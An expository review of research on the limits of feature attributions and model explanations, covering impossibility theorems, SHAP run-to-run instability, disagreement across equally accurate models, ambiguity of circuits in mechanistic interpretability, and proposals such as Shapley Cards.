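In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what a user can infer from attributions that are complete and linear. Complete attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)]. Attributions are linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with marginal filling-in have both properties.

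If a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. The table uses a baseline of 0 and shows four such models at x = 2, where each outputs 1.

| Model | Output for x up to 1 | Output for x above 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x/2 | x/2 | +1 | Output rises |
| B | 2x | 3 − x | +1 | Output falls |
| C | x | 1 | +1 | None |
| D | 3 − 2.5x | x/2 | −2 | Output rises |

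Models A, B and C have the same attribution but respond differently to a small increase in x. Models A and D are identical above x = 1, yet their attributions have opposite signs because their outputs differ at the baseline. All four attributions are correct as comparisons with the baseline. They mislead only a user who takes +1 to mean that a higher x would raise the output.

The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, and applies some test to the attributions to find out. The test's specificity is its lowest probability of answering "rises" across all the models that rise, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" across all those that fall. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both. For complete and linear attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every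 test satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no test is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near x, such as "changes" and "stays the same".

The theorem has two conditions. Part of the comparison group must lie outside the small range of values the user is asking about, and the set of possible models must include models that continue either behaviour outside that range with straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition.

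The proof builds models like those in the table. For any behaviour near x and any number φ, it starts with a model that has this behaviour and ignores all other features. It then raises or lowers the model's output outside the range until the comparison group's average equals f(x) − φ, which makes the attribution φ. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have identical attributions. A test that uses only the attributions returns "falls" with the same probability p for both, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p.

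This is a worst-case result about a single fixed model. It rules out a test that works for every model in the set, but does not show that attributions are usually misleading. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) instead concerns rankings of correlated features across equally good models.

To see how often such an inference might be wrong, Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a family of simple models that includes f = ax² − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the values in the comparison group average 0 and their squares average 0.6. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. With a single baseline of 0.8, which is much closer to the input, the signs would differ only about 2% of the time. The risk of a wrong inference therefore depends heavily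 on the comparison group, even for a model this simple.

### Three tasks on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks:

- **Local behaviour.** The user wants to know whether the output responds to a very small change in a feature. The gradient answers this correctly if the change is small enough, but complete and linear attributions may do no better than guessing.
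- **Spurious features.** The user wants to know whether the model uses something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. An attribution of zero does not show that the model ignores the watermark.
- **Recourse.** The user wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem about recourse concerned inputs near the point where the right advice changes direction, but this one applies to any input.

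People draw such conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' measured survival.

Attributions might be more reliable for real networks than for the models in the proof, because training on data could favour simpler functions. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tested the attributions for 20 cases per network on the spurious-feature and recourse tasks. To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each case, moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies.

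SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because both tasks concern small changes. On images, every method was close to random guessing. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline that set all features to zero than with one that set them to their minimum values.

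These results suggest that the theorem's relevance is not limited to contrived examples. But they cover only small networks and one simple way of reading each attribution, by checking whether it, or its absolute value, exceeded a threshold. A user who combined the attributions with other knowledge of the model might do better.

### Asking the model directly

In the experiments, finding the correct answer for one feature took only 20 runs of the network. SHAP on tabular data averaged over 100 reference cases and up to 500 sets of features, so it used far more runs to produce numbers that barely helped with the task.

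Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach once the user has defined the task, and they prove a guarantee for finding spurious features. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit change in the feature. The user runs the model on n random values of the feature within a range of width δ and concludes that the feature matters if the output ever changes. This never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, the probability of detecting it is

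1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The limit L keeps the model's response from being confined to a range so narrow that random values would miss it. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five runs together have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises quickly when features have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting the effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

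For tasks like these, the result supports replacing the attribution more than it supports adding a goal to it. The goal must still be named, because an analyst can work out what to run from "would a higher income raise this score?" but not from "why this score?" Once the analyst has run it, the attribution adds nothing to the answer. The attribution is still the right answer for someone who wants to know how the case differs from a comparison group.

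Direct queries have practical limits too. A lender can run its own model thousands of times, but a refused applicant usually cannot run it at all. An attribution may also help someone choose which features to test if they don't yet know what to ask. And the guarantee depends on knowing L, a property of the model that neither the prediction nor the attribution provides.

### What the recipient already knows

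In their work on informative explanations, Günther and colleagues make such background knowledge part of the definition. Within F, the set of functions that the recipient considers possible, they define two smaller sets:

- F_predict contains the functions in F that give the same output as the model at x.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the explanation is also correct.

F_predict and F_explain each allow certain combinations of outputs on n random inputs from the population. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. This means the explanation can rule out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction left open.

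Suppose the recipient knows that a one-feature model is a straight line and that it outputs 1 at x = 2. Many lines pass through that point, but only one has a slope of ½, so learning that the gradient there is ½ reveals the output everywhere. If the line might also have tiny wiggles, the gradient is uninformative, because a wiggle at x = 2 could give the function any slope there without changing its output on any of the randomly drawn inputs.

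Too much background knowledge also makes an explanation uninformative. A recipient who already knows that the slope is 1 everywhere learns nothing from a gradient of 1.

To meet the definition, an explanation must do more than rule out some function. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient at x rules out the trees that jump exactly there, but the remaining trees can still produce any outputs on a random sample that the excluded trees could. The recipient therefore learns nothing about the tree's predictions.

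The table gives the main results for tabular data.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A differentiable function, even one with limited slopes, or a polynomial | There is also a limit on how fast the slope changes, or on the polynomial's degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, marginal filling-in | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | The model is a tree with limited depth |
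| Anchor that holds for less than 100% of inputs | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for 100% of inputs | – | The model is a tree, even one of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that is not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth, or the output changes at a limited rate and the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score |
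| Nearest counterfactual | – | The model is a tree of any depth, or a continuous function |

The result for sums of one-feature trees is surprising because such models are the ideal case for SHAP. The attribution for income is exactly the income part of the score, minus that part's average. But if that part can jump at any income, a reader can't infer anything about its value at $41,000 from its value at $40,000.

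Limiting a tree's depth helps because it limits how many different outputs the tree can give. A tree with at most three yes-or-no splits on any path has at most eight end points. One must give the known prediction, which leaves seven for other inputs. If the recipient also learns a counterfactual, that accounts for another end point and leaves six. The explanation therefore rules out some combinations of outputs on seven random inputs.

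A nearest counterfactual is informative without any such limit, because every input closer to x must have the same classification as x. Similarly, an anchor that holds without exception gives the classification for a whole region. Practical tools rarely guarantee either. They search for a close counterfactual without proving it is the closest, and they usually accept anchors with some exceptions.

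The gradient's failure here is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that it correctly identifies local behaviour, because their result holds only for small enough changes. How small depends on how fast the slope changes, which the gradient does not measure.

### Why more explanations do not help

Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations of the same kind, as long as any anchors do not overlap. In a rich enough set of functions, one can satisfy each explanation by changing a function in an arbitrarily small part of the input space. Even with a thousand explanations, a random sample of other inputs can fall entirely outside the changed regions.

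This limits what a user can infer with certainty from, for example, SHAP values averaged over many cases. Günther and colleagues leave for future work whether many explanations could make some models much more likely than others. Few developers would expect a trained model to change its behaviour only at the thousand points someone happened to explain. Explanations can still help developers explore data or find bugs, because developers can test what the explanations suggest, but an applicant or a patient usually can't.

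*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that a counterfactual becomes informative if the provider also states a region around it in which the decision stays the same. SHAP values become informative if the provider also states a region around the input in which they barely change. Even then, the explanation may be of little practical use, because the paper's definition of "informative" allows any region with a positive probability, however small.

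Even stable SHAP values can mislead a reader about how changing a feature would affect the prediction. In one of the paper's medical examples, the attribution for age rises with age among similar patients. A doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk of heart disease if this patient were older, but the predicted risk actually falls. Changing the patient's age also changes the attributions of other features, possibly including chest pain during exercise, and a plot for age alone does not show those changes. The doctor's inference would be safe if the model added up a separate contribution from each feature, or came close to doing so for similar patients.

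### The value of an explanation for a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures how much an explanation could improve a particular decision. The analyst specifies the possible actions, the unknown facts, how probable those facts are, and a score for each combination of action and fact. In the paper's medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, while not ordering one always scores 0.5.

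Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of patients have the disease. Without information about individual patients, the best choice is to order no biopsies, which scores 0.5. Suppose the records could split patients into two equal groups, with risks of 70% and 10%. An ideal decision-maker would order biopsies only for the high-risk group and score 0.6 on average. Doctors without an explanation find some of the high-risk patients and score 0.56. An explanation raises their score to 0.57.

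| Measure | What it compares | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | Ideal use of the case information with no case information | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value | Ideal use of the case information with ideal use of people's unaided decisions | 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04 |
| Behavioural value | People's results with and without the explanation | 0.57 − 0.56 = 0.01 |

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation method, because it depends only on the decision and the available information. It shows whether there is room for improvement, but not whether LIME or SHAP is better. To compare methods, Guo and colleagues also calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the explanation alone. They warn that the resulting ranking may not match how well the methods help people in practice.

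They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction, because the explanation was computed from them. This is consistent with the finding that some explanations are informative, because Günther and colleagues consider a recipient who is unsure how the model works. The ideal decision-maker is instead unsure about the patient and knows exactly how the features relate to the disease. Real doctors don't know that relationship exactly, so an explanation can help them by drawing attention to information they would otherwise miss.

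Guo and colleagues applied the measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI model. Unaided judgements contained only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so they had a lot of room to improve.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words that mattered to the model | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
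| Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Randomly highlighted words | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

All three improved accuracy, but random highlighting helped nearly as much as the real explanation. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than what was highlighted, such as closer attention to the text.

The other experiment asked people to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations added almost no information beyond people's own judgements, and accuracy changed by between −0.02 and +0.01. Guo and colleagues argue that running their analysis on a pilot group without explanations would have predicted this. Someone who sets a precise goal may therefore conclude that no explanation is worth giving.

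### Unknown, mixed and disputed goals

All of this requires someone to state the goal, but the provider of an explanation may not know how the recipient weighs different errors. Guo and colleagues note that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. This changes the level of risk at which they would act.

Suppose that 40% of patients are ill and a hospital can choose between two explanations. The first identifies a fifth of the patients as certainly healthy and leaves the rest with a 50% risk. The second identifies a fifth as certainly ill and leaves the rest with a 25% risk. Without an explanation, a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 20% would order one for everybody. The first explanation spares a fifth of the patients a biopsy, while the second changes nothing. A doctor who requires a risk above 60% would order no biopsies without an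 explanation and benefits only from the second.

When the goal is unknown, Guo and colleagues compare explanations at every such threshold. If one explanation is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for any decision about the same unknown fact, and the provider can choose it without knowing the goal. In the hospital example, neither explanation passes this test, so the provider has to ask the doctor or offer both.

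A recipient may also have several goals at once. A refused loan applicant may want both recourse and grounds for a complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that good recourse advice should also make her able to repay the loan, whereas an applicant contesting the refusal maintains that she would have repaid it without changing anything. Leake's theory covers how to evaluate an explanation once someone has chosen its purpose, but not how people choose that purpose.

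She may not know which of these fits her case until she sees the evidence, so asking her to choose a goal first could keep her from getting what she needs. Huang and Grote also note that some useful evidence is not an explanation. For example, learning that the model was very uncertain about her case would help her argue for overturning the decision, but it wouldn't tell her why the model refused her.

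The people who give and receive an explanation may want different things from it. Leake describes a film scene in which a used-car salesman's car dies during a test drive. He tells the buyer that he must have put in expensive petrol by mistake and that it doesn't suit the car. The explanation is false, but it serves his goal of selling the car well. A true explanation can also be selective. In another of Leake's examples, a manager who wants to avoid blame for layoffs could emphasise an outside expert's part in the decision. Judging an explanation by whether it is fit for its purpose is therefore useful to an applicant only if that purpose is her own.

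Some disputes are about what the decision-maker should aim for. Freiesleben and colleagues judge complaints by the decision-maker's own standards, such as a school's rule that students who cheat should fail. A student wrongly accused of using AI in an exam can appeal to that rule and present evidence. A student who did use AI, and thinks schools should allow it, is objecting to the rule itself, so a better explanation of the cheating detector would not settle the dispute.

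## Repeated runs and retrained models: differences that remain when the question is fixed

Even if an applicant and a lender agree on the model, the comparison group, the filling-in rule and the purpose of the explanation, the lender could get two different explanations by running the same software twice. Hwang, Lee and colleagues demonstrate this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* with an applicant from the German Credit data whom a neural network rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. They ran SHAP five times without changing the network or the application.

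| Feature | Range of attributions | Range of ranks | Runs in which it was in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Current account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Amount of credit | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Length of loan | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

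In one run, the top three features were the amount of credit, the existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the current account and credit history.

The exact Shapley values do not vary, because the model, the input and the value function determine them, but the software only estimates them. With 16 features, the exact value for one feature requires 32,768 sets of features, each averaged over the whole comparison group. Hwang and colleagues used at most 1,024 sets and 100 randomly chosen comparison cases, the number that SHAP's tutorials commonly use.

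A small sampling error can reverse the order of two features with similar attributions. Suppose a score adds up points for income and savings, each with a standard deviation of 12, and the exact attributions are −10 for income and −9 for savings. With 100 comparison cases, each estimate has a standard error of 12/√100 = 1.2. If the two errors are independent, two runs will rank different features first about 40% of the time. With 1,600 cases, the standard error is 0.3 and this happens about 2% of the time.

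### How often the top features change

Hwang and colleagues tested four datasets and five types of model. They ran SHAP five times for each person and compared all ten pairs of runs. For each pair, they measured the distance between the two lists of SHAP values, the overlap between the top three features, and the similarity of the full rankings. They judged whether a difference was large by comparing it with the differences between randomly generated explanations.

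The distance between the numbers almost never exceeded the random level, so the explanations looked stable by the first measure. But for the type of neural network that rated the applicant above, the top three features changed in 24% to 49% of the pairs of runs, depending on the dataset.

How often the leading feature changed also depended on the dataset. For the same type of network, the leading feature differed in 4.4% of pairs on German Credit, 5.9% on a diabetes dataset, and 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000 borrowers. The applicant in the table is an extreme case. For the median German Credit applicant, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

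Explanations can be unstable even when the model's prediction is confident. They generally varied more for people with predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those below 0.1 or above 0.9, but the reverse was true for several types of model on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Hwang and colleagues suggest that when all the attributions are small, the gaps between them are small too, so a little noise can reorder them.

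### What more computation can fix

On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 comparison cases instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training cases almost eliminated the differences. On German Credit, with all 790 training cases, the top three still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for two neural networks. The software still sampled 1,024 of the 65,536 possible sets of features, so using more sets should reduce these differences.

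Explaining 9,000 borrowers with 100 comparison cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds per borrower. Using sixteen times as many cases would take a few minutes per borrower. A lender can wait that long to explain a single refusal, though perhaps not to audit every decision.

Replacing the comparison group with a small number of weighted cluster centres took less computation and greatly reduced the variation between runs, but it also changed the question. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from those for the full comparison group 89% of the time with cluster centres and 6% of the time with random samples. A user who checked only whether repeated runs agreed would have chosen cluster centres, the worse method here.

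Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds. On the two smaller datasets, this generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. More samples can't remove these differences, because each retrained model has its own exact Shapley values.

### Equally accurate models

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) had already measured such differences on two credit datasets and one car insurance dataset. For each dataset, they formed two sets of similarly accurate models. One set contained 100 versions of the best model that differed only in their random training seed. The other contained the top 36 of 1,224 models of several types and settings.

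They then computed Shapley values for 1,000 people, using the same random samples for every model so that sampling noise could not cause the differences. The table gives the chance that two models from the same set would produce conflicting explanations for the same person. "Different top five" means that the five features or their signs differed. "Opposite sign" means that a feature in either top five raised the predicted risk in one explanation and lowered it in the other.

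| Dataset | New seed only: different top five | New seed only: opposite sign | Top 36 models: different top five | Top 36 models: opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 67% | 9% | 90% | 55% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 47% | 10% | 70% | 29% |
| Safe Driver (insurance) | 61% | 1% | 89% | 24% |

Outright contradictions were much less common when only the seed changed. The decisions were also more stable than the explanations. If a company accepted half of its applicants, two models from the same set would disagree about 4% to 13% of them. On two of the datasets, the variation in the models' predictions for a person was almost unrelated to the variation in their explanations.

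Accuracy is an average over many people, while an attribution depends on how the model responds to changes in one person's features. For example, suppose two correlated features, a and b, are always equal among real applicants when measured from their averages. The three models below then make the same prediction for every applicant, so no amount of data from this population can distinguish them. The attributions use marginal filling-in for an applicant with a = b = 1.

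| Model | Output | Attribution for a | Attribution for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2a | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3a − b | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Brunet and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models. Among models whose error is within a fixed margin of the best, the possible range of a feature's coefficient widens as its covariance with another feature grows. If the range includes zero, the attribution can change sign.

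Models' explanations can also differ when the features are uncorrelated. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated credit scores from a known linear formula with four independent features and trained five types of model on them. All five had low error, but two reversed the order of the least important features, whose true importances were 24 and 25. This is a milder problem than a change of sign. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* also finds systematic differences between the explanations of tree-based and linear models that make identical predictions, with both SHAP and LIME.

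Sometimes the explanations differ because of a setting that someone could report. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained 1,000 logistic regressions on each of ten splits of the data to classify breast tumours. The runs varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients. The SHAP explanations, averaged over the test patients, formed two groups on every split, while mean accuracy ranged from 96% to 98%. One group put more weight on the tumour's size and the other on its shape and variability. When Bensmail fixed the regularisation strength, the explanations on each split were nearly identical.

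The two groups are weaker evidence of two distinct mechanisms. Bensmail subtracts the average explanation from each one and rescales the results to the same length before grouping them. If the explanations were spread evenly along a straight line, this step would move them to two opposite points and create two groups. The original explanations lie along a smooth curve. The models also differ in their predictions. On one split, typical models from the two groups gave probabilities of cancer that differed by more than 0.1 for 76 of the roughly 170 test patients. For one patient, the probabilities were 0.72 and 0.04.

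### Why no ranking can satisfy every model

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that correlated features can make a conflict between models unavoidable. They consider three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same for every acceptable model.
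- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns what the attributions add up to.)

Suppose one acceptable model gives feature j more credit than feature k, and another gives k more than j. A complete ranking must put one ahead of the other, say j ahead of k. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for the second model, so it is unfaithful to that model, which gives k more credit. The same reasoning applies if k is ahead of j, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

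The proof works only if two acceptable models rank the features in different orders. Correlation makes such a pair likely but does not guarantee it, since one of two correlated features may matter so much more that every acceptable model ranks it first. If instead two features play the same role in the data and the training method favours neither, each ranks first in half the models, so any fixed order is wrong for half of them. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

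The theorem concerns importance averaged over many cases, but the same proof works for a single prediction if the order of importance for that prediction differs between two models. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single cases are on average at least as unstable as averaged rankings, because averaging removes some of the variation.

How unequally a single model splits credit between interchangeable features depends on the model's type. A lasso may give one feature all the credit, while a random forest with many trees divides it almost equally. For gradient-boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. This is about 5 times when ρ = 0.9. In their simulations, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, so the formula is at best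 a rough guide.

Conditional filling-in does not generally avoid the problem. It would give (1, 1) for all three models in the table, because a and b are perfectly correlated there. With a correlation ρ below 1, Rozenfeld's formula implies that the gap between the two attributions for this applicant is (1 − ρ) times the gap between the coefficients. The attribution gap is smaller, but it still changes sign whenever retraining reverses the order of the coefficients.

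### What averaging over models gains and loses

Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH, which trains several models and averages the size of each feature's SHAP values across them. In simulated data, the order of two features with a correlation of 0.9 changed 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages over 25 models. Repeatedly resampling the data used to explain one model did not help, because the differences came from training.

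If two features differ only slightly in importance, DASH may need many models. It needs about 2.71 · σ²/Δ² models to order the features correctly 95% of the time, where Δ is the average difference between their attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For two closely related measurements of breast tumours, the formula gives about 120 models. If the features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough. DASH then reports a tie, so its ranking is incomplete.

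The average also loses information about each model. If a lender uses the model 2a and averages its attributions with those of 2b, the result is (1, 1), even though the lender's model ignores b. The average would mislead a developer looking for a fault in that model. Caraker and colleagues therefore suggest showing the single model's values, with a warning that they may be unstable, alongside the average.

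A lender could avoid this mismatch by basing its decisions on the average of the models' outputs. Shapley values are additive, so averaging the models' signed attributions gives exactly the attributions of the averaged model. This is not true of DASH's averages of absolute values.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead proposes training language models that share one library of concepts, one baseline and one way of adding up contributions. This makes explanations easier to compare across training runs. But the models' internal numbers still differ between runs, so the contributions can differ too.

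### The model that made the decision

An explanation of one deployed model can still be correct despite these results. If a lender used the model 3a − b, then b counted against the applicant, even though another model with the same predictions would have counted b in the applicant's favor. In the theorem's terms, an explanation of one model has to be faithful but does not have to be stable.

Caraker and colleagues take a stricter view. They describe a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, and say that retraining could change which of the two matters more about half the time. They conclude that a notice citing income as the main reason for a refusal is "a coin flip". That is true of the training process, but the notice can still be accurate about the refusal. US lenders must cite factors that their system actually scored, and an explanation averaged over models they never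 used could include a factor that played no part in the decision.

Retraining still matters to the applicant because, if the lender replaces the model before she applies again, the advice she followed may no longer work. Brunet and colleagues point out that an explanation may have little value without some guarantee of how long the model will remain in use.

The problem is more serious for anyone using a model to learn about the world. A researcher might use the model 3a − b to argue that b raises the risk of default, but a + b fits the same data equally well and suggests the opposite. If a and b are always equal in the population, more data from it would not settle the question. The researcher would need cases where they differ, an experiment that changes one of them, or outside knowledge. Even a stable average over models does not establish a cause, because bias in the data could affect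 every model in the same way.

### Several circuits inside one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a single trained network can also have many incompatible explanations. They studied mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithm a network uses and where in the network each step takes place. Their explanations cover a network's behaviour on all inputs, whereas a local explanation covers only one input, but the networks were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation.

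Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the correct output by themselves. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

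Part of the reason is that one neuron can fit several logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", but AND if the threshold is 0.7. The threshold also affects how one interprets the neurons in the next layer.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carried out their steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

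The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but neither this nor choosing the smallest circuit left only one interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or locations. This definition is broad enough to include explanations that can all be true. "This circuit can compute XOR by itself" is true of all 85 circuits, just as several parts of a photograph can each be enough for its label. The circuits conflict as explanations only if someone claims that one of them is the way the full network computes XOR. The test for circuits can't show whether that claim is true, because it removes the rest of the network. Méloux and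 colleagues suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for everything it leaves out.

Recent work finds similar ambiguity in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons and finds alternatives more often for uncertain answers than for confident ones. It also finds that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with sampled ones give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Choosing between these methods resembles choosing a filling-in rule, so some of the ambiguity arises because the question is still incomplete.

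The circuit found also depends on the examples used to find it and on the level of detail. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one version of a task often fail on another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are similar across both examples and tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

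### When useful explanations conflict

One response is explanatory pluralism, the view that the world is too complex for a single complete explanation, so several can be right together. Méloux and colleagues note that such explanations often don't conflict, because they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. A gradient and a Shapley value can coexist for this reason. But pluralism doesn't reconcile the circuits, because Méloux and colleagues held both the goal and the kind of simplification fixed. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) makes the related point that checking whether two methods' results agree is a fair test only if the methods have the same goal.

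A more pragmatic response is that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues draw an analogy with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

Li argues that a set of explanations is more useful than one, because any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs and will perform badly if those inputs become common. Li's system uses language models to write explanations of patterns in data, make predictions from them and revise them. The combined explanations gave better predictions than other methods on tasks such as identifying customers likely to leave. This result supports using several explanations for prediction, but it does not show that two conflicting claims about the same model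 can both be true. An attribution for one applicant is also narrower than the explanations Li discusses, because it need not hold for other inputs.

Whether pluralism helps depends on what the explanations conflict about. If debt raised a model's score according to one run of SHAP and lowered it according to another, at least one run is wrong, and the remedy is to draw more samples.

When several models are equally good, each explanation can be right about its own model. Comparing the explanations shows which conclusions depend on the choice of model. In the example with a and b, the separate attributions range from −1 to 3, but the two together add 2 in all three models, so a researcher can report their combined contribution with more confidence than either attribution alone.

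Whether differences between circuits matter depends on what the user wants to do. Any circuit that reproduces the network's output is good enough for predicting that output. But an engineer who disables one circuit to remove a harmful behaviour may find that another still produces it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier evidence of such backups in the language model Llama-2 7B. Several pathways in that model write the answer at the same time, so an engineer who wants to stop that answer has to find all of them.

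## Proposals to record the context, and when each item is needed

Several researchers want explanations to come with a record of the choices behind them. This would help readers tell whether two explanations address the same question about the same model, though it would not make retrained models agree.

Pliatsika makes a detailed proposal for Shapley values, starting from one definition that shows every choice. It keeps the usual weights and writes the value function as

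v(S) = E[g(f(X))], with X drawn from p_S

The result depends on five settings:

- The model is f.
- The outcome function g turns the model's output into the quantity to explain. It can leave the output unchanged, convert it into a rank, or return 1 for one particular grade and 0 for all others.
- The comparison data, D, supply values for the unknown features.
- The explained features can differ from the model's inputs. A doctor might combine two blood pressure readings into one feature, and someone giving recourse advice might leave out age.
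- The distribution p_S is the filling-in rule for when only the features in S are known.

Each combination of settings answers what Pliatsika calls a Shapley question, which is how particular features contribute to an outcome, relative to the expected outcome for hypothetical cases drawn by a given rule.

### A card for one contestant

Pliatsika illustrates this with an invented survival show that sorts applicants into "yes", "maybe" (the waiting list) and "no". Anyone with a muscle mass above 100 gets a "yes", and anyone at 50 or below gets a "no". Between those values, all men get a "maybe", but women get one only if their height is above 50. A neural network learned these rules with 99.3% accuracy. It gives a "no" to a woman with a muscle mass of 91 and a height of 47, and her agent asks why she didn't make the waiting list.

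SHAP's default settings give muscle mass the largest attribution, although her muscle mass was already high enough for the waiting list. Pliatsika therefore changes the outcome function and the comparison data. Pliatsika proposes a Shapley Card for disclosing such settings. The card here is filled in for the agent's question.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended context | The agent wants to know why the contestant missed the waiting list |
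| Person explained | A woman with muscle mass 91 and height 47 |
| Model | Neural network with three inputs |
| Outcome explained | 1 for "maybe", 0 for "yes" or "no" |
| Comparison data | Applicants in the training data who got a "maybe" |
| Explained features | Muscle mass, height and gender, each on its own |
| Filling-in rule | Marginal |
| Approximation | None from sampling the comparison data |

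Muscle mass now gets no attribution and gender gets the largest. A calculation from the show's rules matches this. Everyone in the comparison data got a "maybe", so v(none) = 1. About 62% of them are taller than 50, so fixing only the contestant's gender gives 0.62. About 76% are men, so fixing only her height gives 0.76. Fixing both gives 0. The Shapley values are therefore −0.57 for gender and −0.43 for height.

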